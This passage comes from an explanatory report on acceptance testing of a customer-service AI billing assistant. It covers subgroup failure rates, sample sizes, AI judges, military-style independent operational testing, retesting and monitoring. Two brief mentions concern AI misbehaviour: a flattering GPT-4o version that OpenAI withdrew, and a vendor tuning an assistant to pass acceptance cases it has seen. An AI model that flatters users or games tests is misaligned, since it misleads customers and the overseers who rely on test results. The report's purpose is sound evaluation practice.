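An acceptable overall failure rate can hide an unacceptable rate in one group. Suppose the assistant fails seriously in 7% of conversations with customers in arrears and in 1% of other conversations. Customers in arrears account for 20% of conversations, so the overall rate is 2.2%. This is within the limit, but the assistant fails customers in arrears, who have the most to lose, at almost three times the permitted rate.

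Checking the same threshold in each of the four user groups takes at least 4 × 119 = 476 conversations. The company should recruit equal numbers from each group. People acting for someone else account for only 10% of conversations, so a sample proportional to use would need 1,190 conversations to include 119 of theirs.

Requiring every group to pass makes the test harder for a good assistant. An assistant with a true serious failure rate of 0.5% in every group has only a 9% chance of getting through all 476 conversations without a serious failure. If the company tests 420 conversations per group and allows up to five serious failures in each, the chance of passing rises to about 92%, but the test takes 1,680 conversations. The requirement does not make the company more likely to accept a bad assistant, so its drawbacks are extra testing and wrongly rejected good systems.

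A company that cannot afford the full test for every group can run it for the groups that a mistake would hurt most. If it has too little evidence about a group, it can send those customers to staff until it has more.

### Who judges whether a conversation failed

Experts, users and language models can all judge a conversation, but they are good at different things. A billing expert can tell whether the amount was right. The customer knows whether she understood the answer and whether it solved her problem, but she may not notice a mistake. A model can read every transcript overnight, but it may miss the same errors the assistant does, especially if the two come from the same developer.

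Zhao suggests having experts grade a sample that covers each type of dispute, while rules or a model give preliminary labels to the rest. The graded sample shows how often the model is wrong. Agreement between several model judges would not show this, because they could all make the same mistake.

An AI judge that misses failures will make the failure rate look too low, even if it raises no false alarms. Suppose the judge catches 70% of serious failures. If the true failure rate is 2.5%, it will flag only 1.75% of conversations, and the company needs 170 conversations without a flagged failure instead of 119. If experts estimated the 70% from 100 known failures, the real figure could be about 60%, and the company would then need 199 conversations. False alarms are easier to handle because experts can check each conversation the judge flags.

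The judges and their instructions need version numbers too. If the company switches to a stricter judge in June, the reported failure rate may rise even though the assistant has not changed. Regrading May's conversations with the new judge will show how much of the rise comes from the judge. Experts also need a rule for disagreements, such as asking a third expert to decide when two differ.

### An independent tester: the US military

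FINOS recommends that the business owner and others, such as the head of risk, sign the formal acceptance. This gives the decision to people who will have to answer for it. But someone without a stake in the result should produce the evidence, because the developer wants to sell the assistant and the manager who ordered it wants the project to succeed.

US law separates developmental testing of military systems from operational testing. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, explains that contractors and government staff carry out developmental testing to get feedback on a design, and the government then runs operational testing. The U.S. Code defines operational testing as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions" that determines whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users".

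According to the National Academies, the Pentagon ordered the services in the 1970s to set up test commands that were independent of both the developers and the eventual users. In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Four rules protect the independence and realism of the tests:

- Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major system may not go beyond a limited first production run until it has completed initial operational testing.
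- The contractor's employees may not help to conduct the test, except for those who would also operate, maintain or support the system in combat, according to the U.S. Code.
- An assessment that relies only on computer models, simulation or documents does not count as operational testing under the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces*.
- Before full production, the director reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the system works in combat, as DAU's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016) explains.

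Officials other than the director decide whether to buy the system. They can buy it despite bad results, but they cannot claim to have been unaware of those results.

#### The manual for AI systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies these principles to systems that use AI. Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and the people who work with it. They must consider whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether users recognize and respond to unexpected behaviour. They must also evaluate the instructions users receive.

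The manual requires testers to withhold an independent set of test data from the developers. A company buying a billing assistant could do the same, because a vendor who sees the acceptance cases can tune the assistant to pass them.

The manual does not cover generative AI, but the department plans to update it once testing procedures for such systems mature. The Department of Defense's separate *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing. CNAS (2025), a defence research centre, notes that technical measures may not correspond directly to operational performance.

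#### The costs and limits of independence

Testers who join at the end of a project may find problems when they are expensive to fix. GAO recommends involving testers from the start, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' feedback throughout. Working together this closely makes it harder to keep testers and developers apart, so the company should at least reserve a final set of cases and the final judgement for people who did not build the system.

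Independence also depends on staff. In May 2025, the defense secretary ordered the testing office to cut civilian staff and eliminate functions that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorized civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track programs.

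GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but left remaining staff with more work than they could handle. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that in August 2026 two members of Congress demanded an explanation after the office removed all its public reports from its website. The law still requires an independent tester for major programs, but the office has less capacity to check each one, and outsiders can see less of its findings.

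### When the system changes faster than the tests

Critics of lengthy acceptance testing can reasonably object that the system may have changed by the time the results appear, as the Tennessee tutor had. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that because generative models change constantly, testing a system once and then using it indefinitely is obsolete. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

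Kane and Chaudhry argue that people either trust fluent recommendations too readily or learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. They do not conclude that the military should test less. The Pentagon has also gone from one AI vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

The objection is weaker for a service with many users. A company that handles 2,000 disputes a month can collect 625 conversations in about ten days. If an expert takes ten minutes to grade each one, the grading takes about 104 hours, which three people could finish in a week. A 30-day limit is therefore feasible if the company has already written its criterion and recruited its judges. But a service with 50 conversations a month would need more than two months to collect even 119. Collecting conversations quickly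 also doesn't help when the outcome takes time to appear, as with exam results.

#### Partial retesting

A change to the system, its users or the judges may invalidate only part of the evidence, so the company need not always start again:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | The full acceptance test |
| Edited instructions about late fees | All the late-fee cases and a sample of the others |
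| New tariff | Cases whose right answer has changed, and a check on whether customers now ask different questions |
| New language | The test with customers who write in that language |
| New judge or scoring rules | The grading of stored conversations |

The sample of other cases is necessary because a new instruction about late fees could change how a model answers questions about refunds.

When the company has a new model, it can save work by first comparing it with the old one. It gives both assistants the same 400 written disputes, and experts grade only the cases where the advice differs. If the advice differs in 40 cases, the experts have a tenth as many to grade. This is a sensible first step before the acceptance test with users.

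#### Triggers and monitoring

The company should decide in advance which changes will trigger a retest. The Department of Defense requires program managers to set such criteria for AI systems already in the field, and requires testers to support monitoring that can return a system to an earlier version. The billing assistant should be retested when it gets a new model or when a change calls for a new operational profile. Its acceptance should also have an expiry date, in case small changes add up without triggering a retest.

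Between full tests, the company can check a random sample of conversations. Suppose experts review 100 a week and start an investigation if they find at least four serious failures. If the true rate is 1%, they will raise a false alarm about once a year. If an update raises the rate to 5%, they have a 74% chance of noticing in the first week and a 93% chance within two. A smaller rise, to 2.5%, has only a 24% chance of triggering an investigation in a given week, so weekly checks cannot replace the acceptance test.

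Monitoring helps only if the company can act on what it finds, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. A company that rents its model from a vendor should ask for a contract that guarantees notice of changes and access to the old version while it tests the new one. Without those terms, it may learn of a change only from its customers.

### When a small study is enough

A few conversations can be enough to reject a system. If three of the first 20 end in serious failure, the company can stop the test, because an assistant with a true failure rate of 2.5% would do that badly only about 1.3% of the time. A small study also makes sense for finding common faults, as in the sessions with 15 participants from each user group.

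The company can accept a system on less evidence if mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. If the assistant only drafts replies for experienced staff, who check each one before sending it, the company might accept serious errors in up to 10% of drafts. If a test of 29 drafts finds no serious errors, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit. It should still find out whether staff catch the errors, since busy people may approve drafts without reading them closely.

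If only twelve clerks will ever use a tool, the company can test it with all of them and learn whether each can work with it. However, if each clerk does only one task, the test has a 74% chance (0.975¹²) of missing a failure that occurs in 2.5% of tasks, so each clerk would need to try many tasks.

For rare and severe failures, even a large study may not be the best use of money. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant discloses private information in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, the company would need 2,995 conversations without a disclosure. It would do better to give the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's account, and to have specialists try to break that restriction.
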